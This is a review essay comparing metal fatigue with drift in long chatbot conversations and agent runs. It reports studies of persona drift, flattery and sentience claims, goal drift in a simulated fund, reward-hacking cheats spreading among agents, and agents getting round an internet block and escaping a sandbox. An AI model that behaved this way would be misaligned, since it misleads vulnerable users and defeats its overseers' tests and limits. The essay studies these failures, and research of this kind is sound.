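Under the first equation, each message moves the model a bit further from wherever it already was, as each load cycle lengthens a crack. Under the second, the model's position depends only on the latest message, as the stretch of a spring depends on the weight now hanging from it. The models behaved much more like the spring. The meaning of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

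History still matters, because the user's message depends on the conversation so far. Few people open with the kind of message they send on turn 12 of a painful exchange. A model might therefore drift over a conversation only because the messages become more emotional, without getting any weaker itself.

In one example, a user instructed Qwen to play a broker of illegal share tips, and its internal state moved far from the assistant's. The user then asked a series of practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should research a portfolio. Qwen's state gradually returned to the normal range, although the whole history was still in the context. Metal differs in this respect, because a fatigue crack doesn't heal when the load is reduced. Qwen had consistently given unethical information until then, but it refused the next harmful request, for a fake passport, in half of the runs.

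Drift away from the assistant end of the axis makes harmful replies more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 openings by combining roles with unrelated questions, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further an opening moved Qwen from the assistant, the more often it complied, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52 across the models. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more harmful. Replies at the assistant end of the axis were very rarely harmful.

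They also adjusted the model's activations directly whenever these fell below a set point on the axis. This cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. They then replayed a conversation in which Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With the adjustment, Llama recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. The user's messages were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the model's state.

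Lu and colleagues acknowledge as limits that AI models played the users and that none of the three models tested was at the frontier or reasoned before answering. Fifteen turns is also short for a coding session. In *ContextEcho*, Ding (2026) studied much longer sessions and did find drift in the model's persona. The drift could help the model continue work that used tools, but in plain chat it led the model to break formatting rules and write longer replies. So task-focused conversation may still put a light load on the model.

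### A formula for the tipping point

In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026), two physicists at George Washington University, try to calculate when a model's output will turn from good to bad. They run a few phrases typical of good answers, such as "The Earth is round", through the model and average its internal vectors to get a vector B. They get a vector D in the same way from a few phrases typical of bad answers, such as "The Earth is flat". A third vector, C, is the average for the conversation so far. The dot product of two vectors measures how strongly they overlap.

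If C·D is greater than C·B, the conversation is already closer to the bad answers, and the formula predicts bad output at once. If C·B is greater, good output comes first. The number of good sentences or phrases before the change is approximately

n* = [C·(D − B)] / [B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B))

This applies only when B·D is greater than B·B. Each good sentence then also moves the model's state towards the bad answers, and eventually the model starts giving them. When B·D is smaller than B·B, good output reinforces itself and the model never switches to bad answers.

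If C·B and B·B are both 1, C·D is 0.6 and B·D is 1.1, then the first fraction is -0.4 divided by -0.1, the exponential is 1, and n* is 4. If earlier talk had raised C·D to 0.9, n* would drop to 1. An innocent-looking history can therefore shorten a model's "life" and lead to bad output without any new push from the user. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reports that answers about vaccines or self-harm could flip depending on what they had already asked the model about the shape of the Earth.

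The main test covered seven models and three loaded questions, on the Earth's shape, the danger of vaccines and whether it is fun to hurt people. In 19 of 21 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether bad output would come immediately or later. That is a good score, but the task was fairly easy, because Johnson and Huo made each prediction after the model had produced the first fragment of its answer, and a correct prediction did not have to identify the exact sentence.

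The models were also small and old, from GPT-2 to Pythia-12B, and lacked the safety training that today's chatbots get. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (2026) traces the mechanism to a single effective attention head, one of the many parts a model uses to relate words to each other. In simulations, adding the other components of a transformer block, with random weights, delayed the change by about one step. For commercial chatbots, Johnson and Huo argue mostly that published patterns of failure resemble the formula's predictions.

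Someone must also decide in advance which answers are good or bad, which is easy for the shape of the Earth but hard for a conversation about leaving a marriage. Negation causes trouble even in the easy cases, because "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with the bad answer. The work appeared in the journal *Patterns* in October. So far, the formula has predicted when chatbots will get out of control only in much more modest settings than Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) suggests.

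### Length against content in real chat logs

Johnson and Huo also tested length on real conversations, using the logs that Moore and colleagues had collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They asked what predicts an undesirable reply, and compared several factors across 207,443 chatbot messages:

| Factor | Odds ratio for an undesirable reply |
|---|---|
| Share of the earlier conversation that was undesirable | 4.7 |
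| The user's last message was undesirable | 2.7 |
| Length of the earlier conversation | 1.04 |

The odds ratio for length has an uncertainty range of 0.92 to 1.17, which includes 1, the value that means no effect. Johnson and Huo conclude that the data rule out "length-fatigue".

The researchers are right to doubt that length alone is to blame, but the metal fatigue analogy predicts harm from load, and earlier undesirable content might be a load. Their regression used the share of such content, not the amount. If a tenth of the messages are undesirable, a conversation of 1,000 messages contains a hundred of them and one of 100 messages contains ten. If damage added up as it does in an axle, the longer conversation should be more dangerous even though the share is the same, but the regression found no sign of that.

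This conclusion is less certain than it looks, though. If length did wear the model down, bad replies would become more common as a conversation went on, and the share of earlier bad content would rise too. A regression that already accounts for that share would then leave little for length to explain. The share could also predict later bad replies without causing them. A conversation about secret messages from a conscious machine is likely to be full of undesirable replies throughout, so its first half would predict its second half even if the earlier replies had no effect on the later ones.

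### When the load responds to the model

A cracked axle goes on carrying the same trains over the same track, but what a user says next depends on the reply they have just read. If a model tells someone that their half-formed theory of physics could change the world, they will probably come back with a bolder version.

This can make failures more common over time even if the model never weakens. For example, a chatbot might endorse a false belief 5% of the time when the user mentions it tentatively and 40% of the time when the user insists on it. If a few encouraging replies turn a tentative user into an insistent one, the failure rate rises from 5% to 40% over the conversation, even though the chatbot's response to each kind of user stays the same. A plot of the failure rate against the number of turns would look like wear.

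The logs that Moore and colleagues studied contain signs of such a loop. They used an AI model to label 391,562 messages and found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. It was also 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The labels are imperfect and matched the researchers' own in 78% of a checked sample, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

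*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) proposes a framework for drift that runs in both directions. Yao distinguishes what a message literally asks for from what the system infers about the user's wishes. Early on, the literal message largely determines the reply. As the user reveals more, the system relies more on inference, and the inferences in each reply stay in the context and inform the next one. The user's approval reinforces these inferences. Users who dislike the result tend to leave, so the conversations that last are mostly those in which this reinforcement continues.

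Yao divides the process into three regimes, using "alignment" to mean how well the system fits the user, not how safe it is. In the "low-alignment" regime, the user is wary and often corrects the system. In the "high-alignment" regime, the system seems to understand the user, and corrections become rarer. In the "critical" regime, corrections stop working, and even objections reinforce the pattern. Yao's example is an exhausted user who refuses to write a report for a manager. The assistant treats every refusal as a reason to suggest an easier way to write it, and finally cites the fact that the user is still in the chat as evidence that they want to go on.

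The framework is conceptual and has no new measurements. Its boldest claim is that drift may slow but can't reverse until someone clears the context, because every mistake stays in the text even after the user corrects it. The Qwen example counts against this, since practical questions brought the model back towards its default with the context intact. *Drift No More* (2025) also counts against it, since it models drift as a bounded random process that settles at an equilibrium.

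For example, suppose every turn pushes a model one unit away from its intended behaviour, and the model also recovers a fifth of its distance each turn. It will never get more than five units away, because at that distance the push and the recovery cancel. Whether the conversation lasts 50 turns or 5,000 then makes almost no difference. Yao's loop could still matter, because a user who pushes harder after every reply would keep raising that limit.

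Yao is more persuasive in arguing that part of the effect is stored in the user, whose beliefs remain when a new chat clears the context. Some of the people in the logs also carried the context across themselves. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another, refining it along the way. Fatigue testing has no equivalent, since nobody deliberately transfers a crack from an old axle to a new one.

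### Chatbots in public use

In February 2023, days after Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers, some testers published long conversations in which it declared love or made threats. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day. It began to relax the limits within a week.

The five-turn cap was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show what had gone wrong. It would make strange conversations rarer whether they came from having more chances to fail, from gradual weakening over many turns, or from users steadily raising the stakes.

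OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The admission deserves to be taken seriously because OpenAI can see far more conversations than any outside researcher. However, OpenAI gave no failure rates, and "degrade" can't be literal, since the model's weights don't change during a conversation.

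OpenAI's later *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) suggests another way to describe the problem. It concerns requests that look ordinary on their own but mean something different after earlier signs of distress. A model that answers such a request has made too little use of the conversation, the weakness that Jamil and Schmitt suspected in their medical test. More training on these situations raised safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Those figures come from internal tests of difficult cases, and without the starting rates, readers can't tell how many failures remain.

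OpenAI also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to later ones for a limited time. In these cases, a completely fresh context would be more dangerous than one with the notes, because it would include nothing the user had said the day before.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. If this means that each reply independently has a 95% chance of being acceptable, about half of all conversations would contain a failure by the 14th reply, compared with one in 20 if the figure applies to whole conversations.

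The best-documented individual case is Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that they had discovered a new kind of mathematics together. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts, which run to about a million words. He ran a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages through classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had developed to spot unhealthy conversations. More than 85% of the messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special.

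These percentages cover the whole conversation, so they could have come from a chatbot that flattered Brooks from the first hour or from one that gave way slowly over three weeks. *The New York Times* tried something closer to the transcript test by having Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash take over the conversation partway through. Both carried on much as ChatGPT had. Yet when Brooks described the theory to Gemini in a new chat, it said the chance that the discovery was real was close to zero. The context therefore strongly influenced more than one model, whether or not anything had built up gradually.

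### Clean first replies

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a more systematic comparison in *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark built from real conversations with ChatGPT. They check replies for nine kinds of undesirable social behaviour, including flattery, invented personal experiences and failure to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Most of the benchmark covers only the reply to an opening message. For a separate test, they selected 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT showed none of these behaviours in its first reply but at least one in a later reply.

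They gave 16 newer models these conversations one turn at a time. At each turn, the model saw the original text up to that point, and they scored the reply it wrote. All 15 models that also took the opening-message test did worse on whole conversations. Grok-4.7, the best of them, broke at least one rule in 39% of conversations, compared with 32% of opening messages. When each possible violation is counted separately, its rate rose from 13.8% on opening messages to 20.1% on whole conversations, and GPT-6-Astra's rose from 19.2% to 24.0%.

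Huang and colleagues note that the rise is partly due to repeated chances, since a model fails a check if any of its replies does. Repeated chances could explain all of it. If Grok-4.7 had an independent 13.8% chance of a given violation at every reply, the total would reach 26% after two replies and 52% after five. The actual rate was below both. This calculation is rough, because violations by the same model in the same conversation are surely not independent, but the totals can be explained without assuming that the models weakened.

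Huang and colleagues chose only conversations in which ChatGPT failed late, so the sample can't show that failures become more likely as a conversation goes on. Similarly, an engineer who collected only axles that broke in their second year couldn't use them to show that axles are weaker in that year. The sample is still useful for comparing models on the same late messages. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th on the conversations, mainly because they used more flattery and more artificially human speech there, which their opening replies had shown little sign of.

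This design also prevents the new model's replies from influencing the user. The next message in each conversation is whatever the original user wrote to ChatGPT, even if the new model has just said something quite different. That makes the comparison fair, but the results don't reflect whether a model would calm a user or agitate them further.

### People who talk for weeks

Real conversations differ in length for reasons that also affect the quality of the replies. Someone who wants a recipe leaves after three messages, while someone who is lonely, unwell or convinced they have made a great discovery may stay for weeks. The person who stays would probably have received worse replies from the start.

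Suppose that 90% of conversations are practical, last ten turns and contain 2% bad replies. The other 10% are about whether the chatbot is conscious, last 100 turns and contain 20% bad replies. During the first ten turns, the average rate is 3.8%. From the 11th turn on, only the conversations about consciousness remain, so the average rises to 20% even though the rate within each conversation stays the same.

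In tests that stop at the first failure, sorting can only lower the average failure rate, because the conversations most prone to failure drop out first. Real conversations can continue after the model misbehaves. If flattery and declarations of love keep people talking, the conversations with the most misbehavior last longest, and the failure rate can rise with length even if the model isn't weakening and the pressure on it isn't increasing.

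Moore and colleagues found that romantic messages and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, and they raise the possibility that safeguards weaken over many turns. But they also found that after a romantic message, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages. After a claim of sentience, it was more than 50% longer. Conversation length may therefore be as much a result of the bad replies as a cause of them, and each could easily increase the other.

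Moore and colleagues say their sample isn't representative, since all 19 participants had reported harm and many had come through a support group. Logs like these can show how badly a conversation can go, but not how many people have equally long conversations that end well, or whether the people who were harmed would have been safe with a chatbot that stopped after five turns.

A company with millions of conversations could get much closer to an answer by giving a model the same sensitive message after its real history, after a harmless history of equal length, and with no history. The users who wrote the long conversations would still be unusual, but each message would serve as its own control.

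## Goal conflict in long agent runs

An agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result. Goal drift is the agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. The risk is greatest when the agent's environment keeps favouring a different goal. Each step is then another chance to fail and adds to the record the agent reads before the next step.

### A fund manager with two goals

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced the simulated investment fund that Menon and colleagues later used. An AI model manages the fund with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter, in which the model checks prices, reads its messages, and buys and sells stocks. The two goals favour different stocks, so every purchase shows which goal the model is following.

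The pressure came from news about the fund's struggles or its rivals' success, emails from unhappy stakeholders, and colleagues' technical questions about unrelated matters. None of these messages included an instruction to change the model's goal. If the model strayed from that goal anyway, it began to receive articles praising the new direction.

The drift score is

drift = φ_baseline − φ_pressure

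where φ is the fraction of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that fit its goal. If an agent invests 80% of its money in the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Negative results count as zero. The researchers ran each test with 20 random seeds, which varied the messages the agent received.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all drifted from their assigned goals in tests. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores after 30 quarters were 0.25 to 0.37 for the goal of cutting emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 for the goal of making a profit. The two more capable models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Adding a few sentences telling the agent to pursue only its own goal and ignore the other removed nearly all the drift.

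These curves need careful reading because the score covers all the money invested so far. Suppose an agent buys only the right stocks for ten quarters and only the wrong ones for the next twenty, with the same budget each quarter. Against a perfect baseline, its score is 0 after ten quarters, 0.5 after twenty and 0.67 after thirty. The curve rises slowly, like wear, although the agent changed its behaviour in a single quarter.

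In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion and then switch permanently to cutting emissions. The researchers fixed the date of the switch in advance so they could vary the time spent pursuing profit, up to 64 quarters. They measured drift over the ten quarters after the switch. They added a second score for inaction, which compares how much of the portfolio is still in high-emission stocks at the end with how much is in a baseline run.

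Drift increased with the time spent on the temporary goal, though the amount varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments), it was only slightly slow to sell its old stocks. Failing to sell was generally a bigger problem than buying the wrong stocks.

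### What makes the drift grow

The longer an agent seeks profit, the more text separates its instructions from its next decision, the more examples it has of its own profit-seeking, and the more complicated its portfolio becomes. Arike and colleagues tested these three explanations separately.

To test the effect of length, the researchers replaced the whole profit phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token, then applied the usual pressure. Except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for failing to sell, drift scores were far lower than after a real profit phase, and longer filler raised them only slightly.

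To test for imitation, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had written or done with the same string of random characters at every step. An agent that copied its earlier replies would write gibberish, use none of its tools and get the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of gibberish replies, and the models most prone to drift in the original test tended to be the most affected.

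The researchers conclude that agents drift mainly because they imitate their earlier behaviour, but they call this test only suggestive. They compared five phase lengths for each model, and with five points a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Only one of the six correlations they could calculate between this test and the original exceeded that threshold. A high score on this test may also reflect lost competence, since an agent that writes gibberish hasn't adopted a rival goal.

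The portfolio had little effect on drift. When the researchers cleared the agent's context after the profit phase but left its instructions and investments in place, drift no longer increased with the length of that phase. This helps explain the later finding that newer models often failed to sell the stocks a weaker agent had bought. Those models had inherited both a bad portfolio and a bad transcript, and the older models' results suggest the transcript was the main problem.

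Finally, the researchers swapped the two models' histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a profit phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps because Sonnet's reasoning included reminders of the final goal. Sonnet bought some wrong stocks when it continued GPT-4o mini's history, which it never did when continuing its own. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and Sonnet drifted far less than GPT-4o mini with either history.

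Imitation would fit the Bayesian account of many-example prompts, in which each profitable trade is further evidence that the agent trades for profit. Imitation would also explain why drift was worst when the goal changed. Repeating what it did last quarter can keep an agent on course while its goal stays the same, but after a switch it lacks that option and has to go against the pattern of its whole record.

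### Inherited drift

Menon and colleagues, who found that newer models resisted the pressure but that several inherited drift from GPT-4o-mini, used a score that measured how the money was invested in each quarter, so that an agent could return to zero by correcting itself:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget

If all the money is invested, this is simply the fraction in the wrong stocks.

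Another test of inherited drift used a temporary goal. GPT-4o-mini worked under that goal for 16 or 32 quarters and continued for ten more after the switch. A newer model then took over for ten quarters. Only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift after the shorter history, and only GPT-5.1 did after the longer one. GPT-5-mini, which had recovered well in the simpler handover, no longer recovered reliably.

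Handing a model a transcript that already contains drift is like testing a pre-cracked metal specimen instead of a smooth one. The newer models rarely started to drift, but several of them continued existing drift. A test that always begins with a clean transcript measures only how easily a model starts to drift. Agents often take over unfinished work from other agents, so many won't begin with a clean transcript.

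The analogy fails when a model recovers. GPT-5.1 returned to its goal while the pressure continued, but a cracked axle doesn't mend under the same load. A crack is also a property of the metal, whereas how a transcript containing drift affects a model depends on the model and the task.

The record doesn't have to contain a flaw, either. Some models kept following an old goal after 15 quarters of correct trades, so the record seems to work more like a precedent than a crack in metal.

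A short test of obedience to the developer poorly predicted which models would resist drift. Menon and colleagues gave each model one goal in the developer's instructions and the opposite goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the developer every time. Qwen3-235B followed the developer next most often, although it was one of the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, although they had switched goals immediately when the researchers edited the developer's instructions.

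Newer models showed no failures, but ten runs of 30 quarters without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a constant failure risk of up to about 1% per quarter. At that rate, 99% of agents would fail within 500 quarters.

### Coding agents with conflicting values

In Menon and colleagues' emergency-room simulation, the agent's assigned goal was to prioritize insured patients over uninsured ones, but it faced pressure to treat the sickest first. An agent that gave in to this pressure arguably behaved better, so goal drift, which is a departure from instructions, may not be a departure from good values.

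*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), by the same six researchers, examined this distinction in coding agents. Each agent received 12 programming tasks in random order and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. One rule, for example, required the agent to write passwords directly into the code for convenience. In the versions with pressure, the code included comments supporting the opposite value, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about an official audit. The researchers ran each of three models ten times in every version.

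The agents drifted mostly towards security and privacy. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly broke the rule about passwords when the comments warned against following it, but showed little drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured convenience. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception. When told to protect privacy, it sometimes exported identifiable user records after comments said the full data would be more useful.

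The steepest rise in violations came under a rule to save time by skipping a security check. With comments in favour of the check, GPT-5 mini's rate of deliberate violations went from 0% at the start to 100% by the ninth task. The other two models hardly drifted in this test. The tasks came in random order, so the rise can't be due to harder tasks coming later.

This is one of the better candidates for real weakening, because a chance of breaking the rule that rises from task to task fits the results better than a constant one, though ten runs of one model are not many. If each agent had the same chance of breaking the rule at every task, and always continued once it had, that chance would have to be about 26% to give even odds that all ten had switched by the ninth task. All ten would then get through the first task without a violation only about one time in 20.

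Even so, the rise may not reflect damage. Comments accumulated in the agent's context from task to task, so the current load grew along with the history of past loads. An agent that has read eight security warnings also has more reason to think the rule is a mistake than one that has read only one.

GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly failed to follow the password rule even when no comments argued against it. An AI judge that looked for deliberate violations did not confirm these, so Saebo and colleagues suspect that the agents lacked the competence to follow the rule.

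### Breakdowns and a full context

If agents lose track of their instructions as text accumulates, they should tend to break down when their context is full. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, tested this on models running a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to order goods by email, set prices and restock the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The context held only the latest 30,000 tokens, but the agent could save notes.

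Every model had runs that collapsed. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's context filled up with the average day it stopped selling. The correlation across nine models was only 0.17, and they concluded that a full context doesn't explain the breakdowns.

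The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its context until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. A correlation of 0.81 doesn't show that full contexts cause breakdowns, either. A model that does more each day fills its context in fewer days, and if every message carries the same small risk of a breakdown, it will also tend to break down in fewer days.

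The gaps between when each model's context filled and when it stopped selling support the researchers' conclusion better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its context was full. Context size may still have some effect, since GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger context.

Most breakdowns started with a small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent assumed the goods had arrived by that morning. When its attempt to restock failed, the agent tried to solve a problem that would have gone away within a few hours. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

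The context kept only recent text, so the original mistake must have dropped out of it long before the end of such a run. By then, the context held the agent's own writing about the disaster. In one case, o3-mini started describing its actions in words instead of using its tools, and continued for about 1,300 messages. This looks like the imitation that Arike and colleagues suspected. Agents rarely recovered, but one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did so hundreds of messages after giving up, when it reread an email, noticed the date and started selling again.

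A misread delivery date is more like the flaw where a crack starts than like general wear. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's agents may not make this mistake. The failures were also mainly of competence, although Haiku threatened a supplier with "total nuclear legal intervention".

### When one exposure is enough

Agents need very few examples to start imitating rule-breaking if the examples show that it is rewarded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code specially to pass the faulty test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Passing the faulty test counted as cheating.

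Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of submitted work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
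| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

For GPT-4.1, the first cheat raised the log-odds of cheating by about 4.1, and each of the next two raised them by an average of only 0.5. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 1.9 and 0.2. This looks more like a single load that exceeds a part's static strength than a growing crack, which would show the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of cheating in all 84 cases in which its context included an accepted cheat.

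Agents in this experiment had read a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, which accounts for the 44% in the top row. In another experiment, that sentence led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat without any example, while only 4 of 68 agents cheated with an empty team record and no such sentence.

The cheat's recorded outcome also mattered. When a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In a version where an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. These results suggest that the agents responded to information about what the system allowed, but permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied rejected cheats. The code also showed them how to pass a test that every honest solution failed.

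The effect lasted into the next task if the agent kept its context. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When fresh agents took over with only the earlier agents' notes, 39% cheated.

Cheating can also become more common in a group over time, even if its members don't weaken. Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The cheating spread between neighbours, and across the networks 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

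The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a similar case from a longer run at Google DeepMind. A hundred agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems and had correctly solved 37 after about an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes the grader had wrongly accepted solutions to the other 34 problems. A hundred agents had been searching all that time and only one had to find the flaw, so the sudden failure after an hour of good behaviour is not necessarily fatigue, although it looks like it.

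### Runs of hours, days and weeks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes much longer runs by an internal model that can work alone for hours, days or even weeks. During limited internal use, the model did things that the usual tests had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access until it had built new tests and safeguards. OpenAI did not publish failure rates by the hour.

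OpenAI's main explanation is that a persistent model has more chances to do something unwanted. Earlier models tended to stop when they hit a restriction. The new one kept trying, and in one case it took an hour to find a way around a block on its internet access. A 30-minute test would have missed this, even if the model's alignment did not erode during that hour.

There is also some evidence that alignment weakens during long runs. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. If a model is less likely to remember a rule at step 5,000 than at step 50, its chance of breaking that rule probably rises. OpenAI doesn't report how large the effect was or how much longer the retrained models stayed aligned.

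A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment during security tests and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents tried increasingly risky and forbidden strategies as they put more reasoning effort into a task, and the agents behind most of the incident had used an extremely large amount of effort. Reasoning effort is closely related to the length of a run.

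The agents that worked longest were often stuck on tasks they couldn't solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. Agents finish easy tasks early and have little reason to cheat on them. Long runs therefore involve more impossible tasks, which leave agents few honest options, so misbehaviour would be more common in them even if time itself had no effect. To separate the effects of time and difficulty, OpenAI would have to compare behaviour in early and late hours on equally difficult tasks.

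Some of the change had already happened in training. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. That change is in the weights, so a fresh context wouldn't remove it.

This kind of change could also happen in ordinary use if systems keep training on their own output. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let small Qwen3-8B agents train one another for 20 rounds without human feedback. The average harmfulness of their replies to a standard attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues argue that some loss of safety is inevitable in such a closed system. But their theorem shows only that the system can't gain information about human safety standards from its own output. The system could in principle keep all the information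 it started with, so the theorem doesn't imply steady decay.

OpenAI's agents failed differently from the drifting fund managers. Many spent days looking for a way to pass the test while disregarding the limits on how they could do it. A drift score like the one Arike and colleagues used could be zero for such an agent, because it measures only whether the agent still pursues its goal. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift better may be more dangerous if their goals are bad, since an inability to stay on course currently limits the harm they can do.

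## Order, recovery and a safe level of pressure

In both Miner's rule and simple Bayesian updating, the order of the loads makes no difference, but real metal usually breaks sooner when the heavy load comes first. If a model fatigued like metal, it should give way soonest when the strongest pressure comes first.

### Reordering the same pressure

Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, came close to changing only the order of a load. Simulated users told four models about themselves at four depths, from plain facts about their work to panic and shame. AI judges scored the replies for 26 behaviours, such as agreeing too readily or accepting the user's view of events. Reordering the same disclosures made a detectable difference in only 5 of 416 comparisons in one test and 1 of 416 in another. When the researchers changed both the depth of the disclosures and the number of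 deep turns, 85 of 416 comparisons differed.

That seems to support Miner's rule, and Kwok and colleagues suggest that accumulated exposure matters more than order. But when they changed the average depth of disclosure and kept the deepest disclosure and its position the same, only 10 of 1,248 comparisons differed. If total exposure determined the result, this change should have had a larger effect. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate depth, duration and recency. Confiding in a chatbot is also a very different load from asking it for something harmful.

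Tests on factual beliefs find order effects. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), researchers put one piece of evidence in the 1st, 4th, 7th or 10th place in a list and filled the other places with neutral text. In four models, the evidence moved the stated belief furthest when it came first. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models kept more of their prior belief when the evidence supporting it came before the evidence against it. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), reordering the same observations could change a language model's conclusions, whereas a standard statistical model always reached the same ones.

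So the simple Bayesian account is wrong in at least one detail, because early evidence can count for more than late evidence. It may also be wrong about repetition. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* found that paraphrases of one document were often nearly as persuasive as separate documents. A careful reasoner would give a paraphrase little extra weight, so this result is more like fatigue in an axle, where each repetition of a load counts as a new load.

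### Gradual and sudden escalation

When a model is pressed with requests it should refuse, starting gently seems to be worse, which is the reverse of what usually happens in metal. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks, compared the same levels of request in rising and random order and found more failures with the rising order. In pilot runs for *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a study of mental-health conversations, models tended to refuse an extreme request at the start but were more likely to overstep when the conversation built up slowly, typically in later turns. However, the models had also had more chances to fail by then, and the main study has no sudden version for comparison because the researchers made every conversation in it build up.

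Imitation would explain the difference. If the model copies its earlier responses, granting a mild request makes it more likely to grant the next one, and refusing an extreme request makes it more likely to refuse again. But gradual change isn't always worse. In conversations where users disputed correct answers, Li, Krishnan and Padman found more failures after abrupt shifts, and cumulative drift appeared to be protective.

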